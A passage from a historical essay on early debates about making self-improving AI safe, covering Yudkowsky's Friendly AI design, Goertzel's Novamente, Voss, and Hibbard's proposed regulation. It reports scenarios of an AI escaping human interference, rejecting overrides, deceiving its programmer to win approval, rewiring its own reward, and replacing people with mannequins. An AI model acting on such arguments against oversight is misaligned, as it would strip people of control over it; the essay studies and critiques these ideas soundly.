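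Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override but rejected it, because he thought people's anxiety about such a plan, presumably about who would hold the override, outweighed the danger of not having one. The designers would have to get the machine right the first time, which he took to mean making it tolerate flaws. He wrote that if the Sysop didn't turn against people in its first few hours, they would be safe forever.

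Den Otter also compared the scheme to a government putting a chip in everybody to correct their behaviour. Yudkowsky agreed that people should refuse this from a government, since humans evolved to be corruptible, but he thought an AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after women. This argument addresses only corruption. As den Otter pointed out, a machine with no desire for power can still have a bug, and Yudkowsky accepted full responsibility for estimating that risk without bias. He wrote to another critic that nobody controls their own neurons either, and that keeping control means choosing the tool most likely to work.

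Samantha Atkins took up the argument in September. In *Re: Transparency and IP*, she first objected that a machine that had never been human couldn't understand people well enough to settle their disputes. If it learned to model them that well, it might pick up their troubles too. She also argued that its first goals would come from the people who trained it, and that it would extrapolate from those goals too fast for anyone to discover a dangerous one in time. She did not see how it could impose its peace without violence to some part of humanity. In a second message, she added that any intelligent system, even one without human instincts, may rebel as a matter of logic if it sees those who control it blocking its goals.

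Yudkowsky dismissed the first point. He replied that people have to sympathise to understand each other because they can't inspect the machinery of their own emotions, but an AI with the source code for an emotion could simulate it without being governed by it. To the point about rebellion, he answered "Precisely." If the AI's goal is to be friendly to humans and humans get in the way, he argued, it will remove the interference. It won't remove the humans, because removing interference is only a means of being friendly to them. So the Sysop would "of course" invent nanotechnology and become independent of human interference, without anyone having to instruct it to.

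In the same message, Yudkowsky admitted that he was still thinking the problem through. He could write a complete set of instructions immediately if he had to, but only with dangerous shortcuts, "mostly consisting of temporary reliance on trustworthy humans". He saw human oversight as the danger and a machine free of it as the safeguard, the reverse of what most people would think. He expected that his team would know how to build trustworthiness into the seed AI by the time it was finished. He didn't say who the humans would be or how their temporary role would end.

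Atkins asked whether it is friendly to overrule people for their own good, and whether a machine with that job might decide to alter people to make the job easier. Later she added that such a machine might take away much of people's reason to improve themselves. She preferred to explore the Earthweb, a network that would combine human judgement with software. Alex Bokov, its advocate on the list, thought it would be easier to build than an AI and friendly to human goals by definition. Yudkowsky expected the first version to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices, and had no confidence in any decision process whose only intelligent parts were human.

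Other subscribers doubted that anyone could keep a superintelligence confined. Yudkowsky also ruled out using force on rival builders. He trusted the good intentions of scientists and engineers but was less sure of their competence. In *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* he concluded that all he could do about this was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

### Goals as beliefs

The argument with Atkins persuaded Yudkowsky that he needed to write specifically about Friendly AI, and he planned a small addition to his design paper. Eight months later, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed on 15 June 2001. In it he tried to answer how a machine could correct a mistake in the goals its makers gave it, the question Atkins had pressed hardest.

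His reply to her already contained the central idea, that the AI he had in mind would have no separate store of goals. If the AI thinks some goal ought to have a value of 37, he wrote, that is equivalent to having the goal with a value of 37. He thought a system with rigid, low-level goals could easily be dangerous. An AI can revise its beliefs when it meets new evidence, so if its goals are beliefs, it can revise them too.

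*Creating Friendly AI* applies this to supergoals, the goals an AI holds for their own sake and uses to derive its other goals. The AI is to treat the right supergoal as something outside itself that it may have misunderstood, much as it might misjudge the distance to a star. The programmers' statements are evidence about that goal, not its definition. In the April draft, Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics" and wanted the AI to weigh such statements by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should shift a belief.

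Yudkowsky illustrates how a correction might go by imagining a planet where the side of the road on which people drive is a violent political issue. Dexters want everyone on the right and Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a Dexter programmer tells a traffic-control AI that the right is safer, and the AI trusts her enough to put the odds at 9 to 1 in her favour. (The numbers are only illustrative.) It then compares accident records from six pairs of similar towns, and each result is twice as likely if the left is safer. Doubling the odds on the left six times multiplies them by 64, so they are now 64 to 9, or about an 88% chance that she was wrong. The AI therefore sends cars to the left. Nobody has to reprogram it, because it favoured the right only as a means of preventing accidents.

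A mistake in the supergoal is harder to fix. Suppose the programmer has told the AI to minimise accidents, and it proposes to ban all cars. She objects. If the AI treats her original sentence as the goal itself, it has no reason to listen, since letting her change the goal would lead to more accidents. If it treats the sentence as evidence about the goal, her objection is evidence too. Say the AI had put the odds at 4 to 1 that the goal was only to minimise accidents, rather than to keep people safe while still letting them travel. If her objection is twenty times as likely when the goal includes travel, the odds become 4 to 20, or 5 to 1 in favour of letting people travel, so the AI drops the ban and looks for ways to make junctions safer.

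This is why Yudkowsky expected a young AI to welcome correction. It would want to learn what was right, and the programmers would know some of what it hadn't yet learned. The contents of the April draft list "unity of will" between the AI and its programmers, and a safeguard called "Preserve transparency" that they would maintain together. He hoped that an AI that thought its goals might be mistaken would help people look for the mistakes.

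### When every programmer is wrong

Correction of this kind fails if the programmers all share the error, because none of them will object. For example, they might all be Dexters who have taught the AI that a Sinister's death counts half as much as a Dexter's. Yudkowsky's remedy was programmer-independence, meaning that the AI should reach the right answer even when its programmers are wrong.

Yudkowsky began with how people change their own moral views. He thought that, as they grow up, they are drawn towards consistency, factual accuracy and a lack of obvious bias, and away from circular arguments. The AI was to learn these influences, which he called "shapers", and apply them to what its makers had taught it. In the example, it would trace the rule about Sinisters to loyalty to a faction, and see that the programmers reject such loyalty as a reason whenever a Sinister appeals to it. It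 would then count the deaths equally, though no programmer had told it to. If a later researcher wrote a book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a wholly different and better philosophy, a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would redesign itself along those lines.

Yudkowsky had proposed a test for such ideas while arguing with den Otter. He wrote that a suggestion from the programmers is truly stable only if the AI would come up with it again after somebody removed it. If the AI understood the wishes behind the suggestions, it would also supply any suggestions he had missed.

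The AI was to become independent gradually. Yudkowsky described three stages of the work to the SL4 mailing list. In the first, the programmers build towards general intelligence and the AI alters itself without much understanding. In the second, the AI comes to understand its design and rewrites itself in machine code, and the programmers' work then becomes more like teaching. In the third, its skills rise to the human level and beyond. The structure of Friendliness, such as the ability to treat goals as correctable, had to be complete before the AI wrote its own machine code or became significantly creative about its own design. The AI could learn most of the content of Friendliness, meaning what people value, later.

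He couldn't rely on that order. He knew what would be sufficient for a hard takeoff but not what was necessary, so one might conceivably begin in the first or second stage. The programmers therefore had to finish Friendly AI before the takeoff, or at least give the AI a goal of "controlled ascent", so that it would hold back its own improvement while they finished.

### What the design takes for granted

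Yudkowsky's reply to a familiar objection depends heavily on the AI's understanding. Sceptics describe a machine that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and kills everyone by turning the solar system into computers to do it. Yudkowsky observed that the story is frightening because everyone who hears it knows at once that the machine's behaviour is unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might need no crude rules against killing. But an AI can understand a judgement perfectly and not act on it, so the programmers also have to make its supergoal refer to the right thing. The candidates are easy to confuse. An AI that tries to find out what the traffic programmer would approve of could get her approval by hiding the effects of a ban on cars, which would not work for an AI that tries to find out what she meant.

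The programmers must also first give the AI a sound way of weighing evidence. If it wrongly decides that the programmer objects to everything, it will treat her objection as equally likely whichever goal is right. The odds will then stay at 4 to 1 however many times she objects. The same problem arises if the AI becomes too sure of itself early on. It listens to people only as long as it thinks they know something it doesn't, and the design intends it to reach a point where they no longer do. If it wrongly concludes that it has reached that point, it will act just as confidently as if it were right.

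The dispute between the Dexters and Sinisters is also an unusually easy case. Yudkowsky invented it because he couldn't think of any interesting real dispute that people had argued entirely in terms of consequences. Two people can agree on every accident figure and still disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety. If careful reflection leads them to different answers, the AI has to choose between them, or between their ways of reflecting. In 2004 he proposed collective volition, which turned from the programmers' standards to those of humanity as a whole.

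He also recognised that an AI open to philosophical argument might have a more fragile morality, but he set this risk aside while describing the ideal. An AI open enough to adopt *Creating Friendlier AI* could also adopt a worse book with persuasive arguments.

Controlled ascent is hard to reconcile with something he had told den Otter. He had considered making a seed AI pause before it was clever enough to discover an objective morality, if there was one, so that humanity could first enjoy what would feel like about two million years. He gave up the idea because an AI unsure whether to pause would reason that it could become certain by upgrading itself a little further, and he couldn't fault that reasoning. An AI on a controlled ascent might reason the same way. It has a better motive to wait if it believes that its goals may contain an error and that a cleverer version of itself would make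 the error worse. But it has to believe this before the takeoff, when by his own account it may know little about what people value.

When Eugene Leitl asked Yudkowsky how he could predict the growth of the AI's core, Yudkowsky said he didn't propose to. He said it would be friendly or unfriendly, or he would have misunderstood what was going on, and that all else being equal it should be friendly. He expected misreadings of the Sysop's instructions to show up early and harmlessly, at about the time his team tried to teach the AI to count to three. That is plausible for a machine that misunderstands ordinary words, but less plausible for an error that has no effect until the machine has the power to act on it.

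Yudkowsky nearly had a system to try some of these ideas on. After he visited Webmind, Goertzel asked him how to make the company's AI Friendly using its existing architecture. Yudkowsky set aside his other work and sent a paper with diagrams within about a week, but Webmind then closed. Goertzel soon disagreed with him about how a machine should acquire its values.

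## 2001 to 2005: commercial builders and the dispute over teaching values

Goertzel admired *Creating Friendly AI*, and by March 2002 Yudkowsky had asked him to explain how Novamente's goals would work. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) is a newly written section of a book on the design, which he sent to the SL4 list. Goertzel doubted that a machine would keep the goal Yudkowsky wanted to give it once it began rewriting itself, and the two argued about this through the spring. Voss, at Adaptive A.I. Inc., worried less because he expected a rational machine to be fairly moral.

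### How a goal might drift

Novamente stored its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, and some nodes represented goals. One of these, MaximizeFriendliness, was very close to Yudkowsky's idea of Friendliness. The design had no fixed ranking of goals. But programmers could imitate Yudkowsky's scheme, in which every other goal serves Friendliness, by keeping that node constantly active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of it.

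Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will try to make itself more Friendly whenever it changes itself. Goertzel asked what would happen if the AI made a small mistake and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use this worse judgement to plan its next change, which might make its judgement even worse. He thought some error of this kind was almost inevitable.

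He gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows why small errors could matter. If each rewrite preserves 99% of the AI's accuracy about what is Friendly, about 37% remains after a hundred rewrites and less than 1% after five hundred. If each rewrite instead adds one unit of error but the AI also finds and repairs a tenth of the error it already has, the total levels off at ten units, where the repairs cancel the new error. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the AI can still recognise its mistakes after its judgement has changed.

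Goertzel expected Novamente's concept of Friendliness to change even if the system had a second goal of keeping it fixed, because a concept in Novamente gets its meaning from its links to a huge number of others. The node for Friendliness could stay the same while the concepts linked to it changed. For example, an AI might keep a rule against harming people but gradually change what it counts as harm.

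Goertzel suggested that an advanced Novamente might keep a humanly acceptable idea of Friendliness only if it lived among friendly people, since people who often talk to each other tend to mean the same things by their words. He didn't present this as a complete solution. The machine's companions could correct it, but only for as long as it cared what they thought.

### Abstract values at the top

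In May, Goertzel (2002) went further in his essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, calling a goal system with Friendliness at the top "intrinsically unworkable". He thought kindness to humans was too specific a value to start from, though he did want future machines to value people and not regard them as most people regard ants or "instances of Microsoft Word".

He distinguished basic values, such as valuing human life, from derived values, such as rules against killing or abortion. Nearly all cultures value human life, he argued, but they disagree about the rules that follow from it. Most Americans accepted capital punishment, while many other nations considered it barbaric. If humans differ this much, nobody should expect a machine unlike a human brain to arrive at one culture's rules by itself.

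Goertzel had proposed in the 1990s that minds organise themselves as a "dual network", which is both a hierarchy and a web of associations. More abstract ideas are higher up, and the part of the mind that handles an abstract idea has a good deal of control over the parts that handle its special cases. In a value system organised this way, "value life" might be above "value human life", which might be above "do not kill". He believed that complex systems naturally settle into this structure. On this view, if programmers put a concrete value at the top, self-modification will soon overturn the hierarchy. If they start with abstract values at the top, the structure is already stable and the values are more likely to survive repeated rewriting.

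He presented the dual network as a hypothesis, and the evidence from human cultures supports it less than he suggested. People agree on many basic values because they share a biology, as he said about the urge to protect children. That urge is fairly concrete, and it has lasted because evolution built it in, so its persistence is little evidence of whether abstract values last longer in a machine.

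Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied that Goertzel had confused the ordering of ideas by generality with the ordering of events by cause and effect. A father may work to feed his daughter, for example, even though "work" is a much more abstract idea than "my daughter". Yudkowsky thought that goals tend to involve ideas of middling generality, which psychologists call basic-level categories. "Chair" is one, while "furniture" is too general to picture and "kitchen stool" is needlessly specific. He expected much of Friendliness to be easy to think about at this level. He also thought a very abstract goal could be kept stable without great difficulty if the AI knew how the goal applied to concrete cases and kept getting feedback, even if that was only a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

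This is a good answer to the claim that a concrete top-level goal will inevitably be overturned. It doesn't show that the goal would last, and the button helps only while the programmer can judge what the AI is doing.

Goertzel's scheme might not protect people even if he was right about abstract values. He wrote that for an AI with "value life" as a basic value, valuing human life might be a derived rule, with a status like that of valuing cows in human cultures. Under his theory, derived rules are the most likely to change.

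### Programming some values and teaching the rest

Goertzel considered copying a human brain, which would start with human values but also human aggression. He also considered breeding artificial creatures and letting the compassionate ones reproduce. He preferred to engineer an AGI directly, partly because he was already trying to and partly because he expected it to work sooner.

He divided the values he wanted into "Easy" and "Hard" by how easily programmers could wire them in. The Easy ones, which a machine could measure mathematically from the start, included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of them and preserving old ones that had proved valuable. The Hard ones required concepts such as life and happiness, which a young AI would have to learn. Philip Sutton, a subscriber to the AGI list, quoted the Hard values in *I've just read Ben's article*: preserving life, making other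 living or intelligent systems happy, and valuing human happiness and existence.

Novamente had a PleasureNode, roughly equivalent to the signals that produce pleasure in a brain, and the system's simplest goal was to increase that node's satisfaction. The programmers had wired the node to respond to the Easy values. For the Hard values, teachers would directly increase the system's pleasure when it was around living things or happy people. After enough repetitions, it would learn that these were valuable.

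A teacher could increase the system's pleasure whenever a visitor smiles. For this to work, the system has to see the smile, but Goertzel acknowledged that Novamente lacked suitable senses and that he was putting off adding them for at least a couple of years. The system also has to draw the right lesson, and it might learn to value happiness, smiles, or whatever makes the teacher press the control. Once it can rewrite its own code, it could also increase the PleasureNode's satisfaction directly and ignore the visitors.

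Goertzel considered waiting until the system had its own concept of human happiness and then linking that concept to the PleasureNode. But he expected the concept to be spread across many nodes and hard to find. He also thought that making the link might change the concept, and that later rewrites would probably undo the link. Overall, he gave the Hard values "at least a prayer of survival" and said that nobody could know.

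Sutton argued that, for this reason, builders should not launch AGIs until they had worked out how to wire in the most important values. He suggested giving a machine built-in ways to recognise early examples of life or happiness, which it could then extend through experience. He also pointed out that a wired-in value would influence what a young machine learned, and might have lasting effects even if the machine later discarded it.

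### Who would decide

Goertzel wrote that by a positive force in the universe he meant one "in accordance with Ben Goertzel's value system". But neither the March draft nor the May essay names anyone who would decide what to do as Novamente approached human level. Goertzel ran the company, so he might have assumed that he would decide, but he didn't say so, or say whether his staff or customers could stop him.

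Goertzel also didn't ask other builders who would allow a system to start rewriting itself. In *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*, Goertzel (2002) circulated a long questionnaire for comparing designs. He asked how much of a system's morality was built in, whether its code was open, and what instruction it would get "and by whom". Two years later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, he proposed giving an AGI the job of Singularity Steward, but that proposal was about what a finished machine should do.

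In *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*, Goertzel suggested making the first Novamente "a kind of Oracle". Its one top-level goal would be to answer people's questions in the way that best helped them understand. An Oracle would leave decisions to whoever was asking, so its owners would still have to choose who could ask. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his 2002 essay, because the Oracle's top-level goal would require it to judge how well people understand something, and understanding is at least as difficult a concept as happiness.

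### Experiment or design

On 3 May 2002, Yudkowsky answered Goertzel's general argument for experiments in *Re: supergoal stability*. Goertzel had written that it is very hard to predict from first principles whether a complex system will be stable. Rough arguments about the stability of weather systems were popular until the 1970s, when Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Goertzel suspected that researchers would begin the real study of goal systems only when they had AIs of "chimp intelligence" to experiment with.

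Goertzel thought an AGI could in theory do without a basic value of self-preservation, because it would value itself for the good it did. But he had already found that his prototypes needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy. They had to treat using up all the available memory as bad immediately, without first working out that it would eventually be bad for others.

Yudkowsky objected to the comparison with weather. An AI that improves itself is making choices, he wrote, so a designer who sees only random drift will miss the forces that counteract that drift. He didn't think designers could take those forces for granted, since the ability to choose well was part of what they had to create. He considered an idealised human reasoning about morality a better comparison than weather, but warned against relying even on that, because any comparison leads people to expect behaviour that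 nobody has built.

Yudkowsky was right that a mind, unlike a storm, can notice and correct its own mistakes. But people also make choices, and their values can still change in ways they would once have rejected. He didn't show that a Friendly AI would do better. Goertzel's analogy also weakens his own proposal. If small differences matter so much, testing a system at chimp level may reveal little about how it will behave once it is far cleverer than people. Goertzel could reply that people can still learn general principles from simple cases. Lorenz, for example, discovered chaos in a simplified computer model of the weather.

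Yudkowsky didn't know how little a hard takeoff required, so he couldn't be sure that a test system would be too weak for one, though he didn't say in this message that experiments were dangerous.

Novamente addressed that danger later, in Bugaj and Goertzel's *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007). They wrote that only a "truly irresponsible" team would build an AGI without first teaching ethics to a version whose hardware or software limited its intelligence. They conceded that after launching an unlimited system, a team could not know how much time it had before a takeoff. The team would therefore have to get the ethics right before launch, which brought Bugaj and Goertzel closer to Yudkowsky. They still rejected a single "be nice" supergoal and wanted to teach mostly by example.

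But the same authors also thought it wrong to deprive an AGI of the freedom to grow, and warned that rigid constraints might produce something like a rebellious teenager. They suggested that the only ethical way to prevent self-modification was to build a system with neither the desire nor the ability to do it, and they doubted that anyone could. They didn't say who would decide when to remove the limit.

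### Yudkowsky decides he isn't ready

Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had recognised the problem of Friendly AI by 2001 but had not let it stop him. He changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He concluded that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him, and decided he had to say "I'm not ready to write code", which he described as a sure way to lose status among people who build AGI.

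He compared the situation to walking on ground that may contain a landmine. Having excellent reasons for taking the next step, or being more careful than everyone else, has no effect on the mine. He wrote that while he was ignorant, he could have been saved only by refusing to proceed until he knew the ground was safe. Goertzel had treated the same ignorance as a reason to build something and study it.

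Legg, the future DeepMind co-founder, objected in the comments on the essay. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. He also expected that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that the problems of Friendly AI were problems of AGI, and that other builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic ones he had already worked out. Another reader told Legg that moving faster was pointless without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

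Legg's objection exposes a weakness in the comparison, because standing still protects nobody if several people are crossing the field and any of them can set off a mine that kills them all. But this gives careful builders a reason to hurry only if their own hurried design would be safer than a rival's.

Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event. In April 2003 he was still looking for programmers, so he hadn't given up on building an AI. The change is clearer in what he wrote about other projects. In January 2005 he wrote that if Novamente should "ever cross the finish line, we all die", and that if he didn't believe this he would be working for Goertzel "this instant".

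Goertzel nevertheless became the Institute's director of research. When a reader asked in 2010 how he and Yudkowsky had settled their argument, Yudkowsky answered that each thought the other "mostly harmless". He added that he thought this of Goertzel entirely because he didn't expect him to succeed. They hadn't settled it, and that October Goertzel replied to the Institute's warnings in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

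### Voss and the rational machine

Voss explained his position on 10 December 2005 at a meeting about the law of "transhuman persons" in Melbourne Beach, Florida. He warned the audience that he had no room to support his more controversial statements, so parts of his case are only sketched.

Voss had once considered whether anyone could derive a moral system from rationality, and had come to think that virtues such as honesty and integrity were "just a by-product of rationality". He expected an AGI to see the implications of its actions better than people do. He thought it could also improve its owner, by whispering in their ear to ask whether losing their temper was really smart.

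One way to complete the argument is to say that liars eventually lose the trust of people they need, so a mind with enough foresight will be honest. This reasoning fits a trader who has to deal with the same customers next year better than a machine that no longer needs anybody's trust. At a 2007 conference where Voss also spoke, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew nearly the opposite conclusion about where rationality leads. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to protect themselves and acquire resources, which could make them dangerous competitors.

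Voss feared the people using an AGI more than the AGI itself. He found an AGI with no mind of its own "much more frightening" than one with a mind, because it would be only as moral as its user, whereas one with a mind might be benign and rational. He saw little evidence that an AGI would harm people unless someone had designed it to. He also doubted that it would want life or liberty, because he thought evolution had given people those desires.

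These views are hard to reconcile. An AGI that refuses a criminal's orders must care about something besides obeying its user. Yet Voss also thought AGIs were "unlikely to have their own agendas", and a machine with no agenda might be the obedient tool he feared. He did suggest that AGIs might be "moral amplifiers", which make good people better and bad people worse.

He had little hope that the law would help. Governments might try to keep AGI for themselves and forbid it to ordinary people, he said, but a ban would be impractical and there would be no time for one. He expected AGI in three to six years and thought it would then pass human abilities too quickly for adversarial courts to keep up. By 2007, according to Bailey, he was predicting AGI "almost certainly" within ten years and quite likely within five. None of these forecasts came true.

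### What the companies had to sell

Voss treated a commercial purpose as a kind of safeguard. He said it would make a big difference whether his company or the military built the first AGI, because a machine designed to help people in their daily lives would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to kill an enemy. That is a reason to prefer one builder to another, and also a reason for the preferred builder to hurry. Voss also called AGI the fastest and most direct way to improve the human condition.

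Yudkowsky thought that business made founders fear the wrong things. He suspected that running out of venture capital or seeing a rival's success in the newspapers was more real to them than killing everyone by mistake, though he admitted that it was unsafe to say what other people were thinking. The danger of running out of money was real to Goertzel, who had seen Webmind close for that reason.

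Novamente could support itself by consulting, without selling its AGI. When it developed a product from its AGI work, it chose one that suited its ideas about teaching. In 2007 Bailey described Goertzel's plan to put virtual babies or pets into online worlds such as Second Life, where people would want to play with and teach them. These customers would provide the social experience that Goertzel thought a young mind needed.

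But they would also be teaching without supervision. Goertzel had noted in 2002 that Yudkowsky wanted to keep a young AI away from the outside world, including the Internet, until it understood Friendliness. Bugaj and Goertzel wrote that it matters who trains an AGI, and that an early one would be most likely to learn bad behaviour by imitating its human companions. The pets' software, called the PetBrain in *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel 2021), was due to appear in an online children's game in April 2010.

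## 2003: the argument for government regulation

Neither Yudkowsky nor Voss thought the law could do much to make AGI safe. On 9 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, challenged that view on the SL4 and AGI lists. He had written a book about superintelligent machines but wasn't trying to start a company to build them. He thought AI was sure to be unsafe unless a broad public movement pushed elected governments to regulate it.

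### Why the Institute wanted no rules

Hibbard mainly criticized the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky thought that if Congress or a committee took over, it would enforce whatever guidelines it found most plausible. Judging by the proposals he had heard, he expected these to be "unbreakable" rules in the style of Asimov's laws. He feared that lawmakers would treat an AI's ability to question its goals as a loophole, although his design relied on that ability to correct the programmers' mistakes.

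Yudkowsky also doubted that inspectors could check the right things. Foresight's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can confirm that a device does this. With more effort, an inspector might confirm that an AI treats its programmers' statements as evidence about its goals, but not that the programmers were honest with themselves in making them. Yudkowsky compared a law regulating AI in this way to one requiring programmers to write modular code (code in separate, self-contained parts). Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

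He conceded that a review board could help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he worried about the chaos it might cause in all the others. He thought a ban, as with nanotechnology, would give an advantage to those who ignored it. In October 2000, Brian Atkins had asked in the thread *Let's hear Eugene's ideas* whether the government would watch every line of code that "every hacker on the planet" typed. Another subscriber in the thread doubted that scattered hackers could build an AI in hiding, saying it would be orders of magnitude harder than any open-source project of the time.

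Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers is the weakest part of his case, and his own chapter gives a reason to doubt it. He wrote that faster computers reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI but not the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness. With enough hardware, "any good hacker" might build an AI. The leading project might then be the one with the biggest computer, and its staff might have no special talent for making an AI safe.

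### Selfish owners or careless builders

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion machines owned by rich institutions, not on the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. Individuals who wanted to serve everybody might have the breakthrough ideas, but they would publish them, sell them or produce them for an employer. A government might also seize the ideas, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. Whoever owned the machines would choose the AIs' values, which would be profit for corporations and political and military power for governments. Hibbard wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules like those for cars and household chemicals.

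He also complained that the Institute's guidelines didn't define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". A company could therefore follow them exactly and still decide that any objection to its profits was mistaken.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it values representative of humanity. Anyone who didn't know how would get a machine that did something they hadn't intended, so people who fought over its values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people produce an AI by brute force without understanding it.

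This shows, at most, that fair values are no harder to install than selfish ones, and an owner who could install either might still prefer the selfish ones. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who could master the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but the researcher with the skill may not be the person giving the orders. He said that the Institute was a nonprofit, that he was not for sale, and that he controlled only his own choices. That last point is a reason to want some other safeguard for other people's choices.

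Yudkowsky admitted his theory was incomplete. He said he couldn't yet write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He saw "Not a chance" of enforcing Friendly AI on somebody who opposed it. Hibbard answered on 11 May that government workers already regulate nuclear power, and that he had never claimed regulating AI would be simple. The comparison is limited because reactor inspectors know roughly what a safe reactor looks like and nobody knew this about AI, though a regulator can still refuse permission to build a design without being able to tell whether it is safe.

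### How much time a government would have

Yudkowsky had listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's proposals and rejected them all. One was that there would be no hard takeoff. Hibbard protested that he had never said this. Durant Schoon, a subscriber who defended the Institute, wrote on 14 May that if an AI advanced too quickly for anyone to control, no regulatory guidelines could help.

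On 23 May, in a message that Hibbard quoted three days later, Goertzel wrote that the key point was how quickly AI would arrive. He thought regulation and careful peer review might be useful if it arrived gradually, but that much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. He himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and didn't find that very reassuring.

In his answer, Hibbard forecast a soft takeoff. He thought real machine intelligence was decades away because no research at the time had made significant progress in connecting words to experience. He argued that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses if it has never connected the word to the sight, sound and smell of one. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, since good judgement takes long experience and a cleverer mind might need even more of it. He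 predicted that in that time machines would start to surprise people, voters would become frightened and politicians would act.

He saw three options for governments. They could prohibit AI, as the technologist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* in 2000, but people would want the wealth and leisure it brought, and outlaws would build it anyway. They could leave it unregulated, but the public would no more accept this than unregulated nuclear power, and even well-meaning institutions might fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons. The third option was regulation, which he called the best of a bad set of choices. He wanted it to wait until some project made a breakthrough, because he thought earlier rules would be counterproductive.

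He pointed out that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, in reply to people who thought government employees were too stupid to judge an AI design. He added that designers would have to prove their case to the regulators. Projects that hid from regulators would have to conceal their computers, staff and network connections, while those that cooperated could draw on enormous resources. He could imagine a public project for safe AI on something like the scale of the US federal budget, then about $2.3 trillion. He called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem", but hoped that non-democracies would go on disappearing and that the richer democracies would reach a safe Singularity first.

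The answer about hidden projects works if AI needs a lot of hardware and many people. The answer about other countries is little more than a hope. His wish to wait for a breakthrough depends most heavily on a soft takeoff, because in a hard takeoff the first clear sign that a law is needed would come too late.

But a hard takeoff doesn't by itself rule out regulation, because a law could be in force before the takeoff began. To reject such a law, Yudkowsky also had to show that nobody could write a useful one in advance. On 26 May he challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that no previous supporter of regulation had met this challenge.

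### A draft law

Hibbard answered on 29 May with a draft rule, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement. The rule would require any machine that learned and could perform at least *N* operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial value. He guessed that *N* might be 10<sup>15</sup>, which was 25 times the speed of the large computing centre he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would probably first appear. Harmless learning programs that needed more power could get exemptions.

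He described two ways to enforce this. In the stricter version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. Since only a few factories make the many chips in use, the government could require manufacturers to build a control into every powerful chip. The chip would detect when it was working on one problem as part of a large cluster, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. A builder using chips of 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, for example, would need a thousand of them to reach the limit. The police would also recruit informers, since an ambitious project involves many people, who take bribes and fall out with each other.

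In the milder version, private projects could get licences, but inspectors would join their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that the machine complied. Treaties would create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Several US bills of 2026 would also set up a federal regulator for the most advanced AI.

Hibbard listed developments that could upset the scheme. Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, one ten-thousandth of his limit. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to work in a remote province of Kazakhstan.

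The small builders were counting on the Novamente case, in which a clever design takes the place of expensive hardware. If they were right, Hibbard's limit would not affect them. But it would restrict the people Yudkowsky had warned about on 10 May, who had huge computers and no idea what they were doing. A limit already in force would reduce that danger even in a hard takeoff, an advantage Hibbard would have given up by waiting for a breakthrough. Yudkowsky had a different reason to resist such a limit, which was that slowing computing might let nanotechnology arrive before AI.

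### Happiness as a measure

The draft rule also specified the machine's goal. Hibbard believed that intelligence is fundamentally reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a score and learns to act in ways that raise it. Human experts would train a program to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the score. This would define the AI's goal precisely without relying on words like "good". Hibbard also told Schoon that it would keep humans "in the loop". An AI whose rewards came from human happiness would have no motive to design a successor that could do without humans.

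Schoon worried that such a machine might flood people's brains with chemicals that made them blissful. Hibbard answered that drugs bring only short-term happiness and that an intelligent AI would learn this. Yudkowsky objected more broadly, in a passage Hibbard quoted on 30 May, that "Euphoride", an imaginary bliss drug, would satisfy the measure, but so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would seem to work well until it could replace people with mannequins and calculated that it could win the fight.

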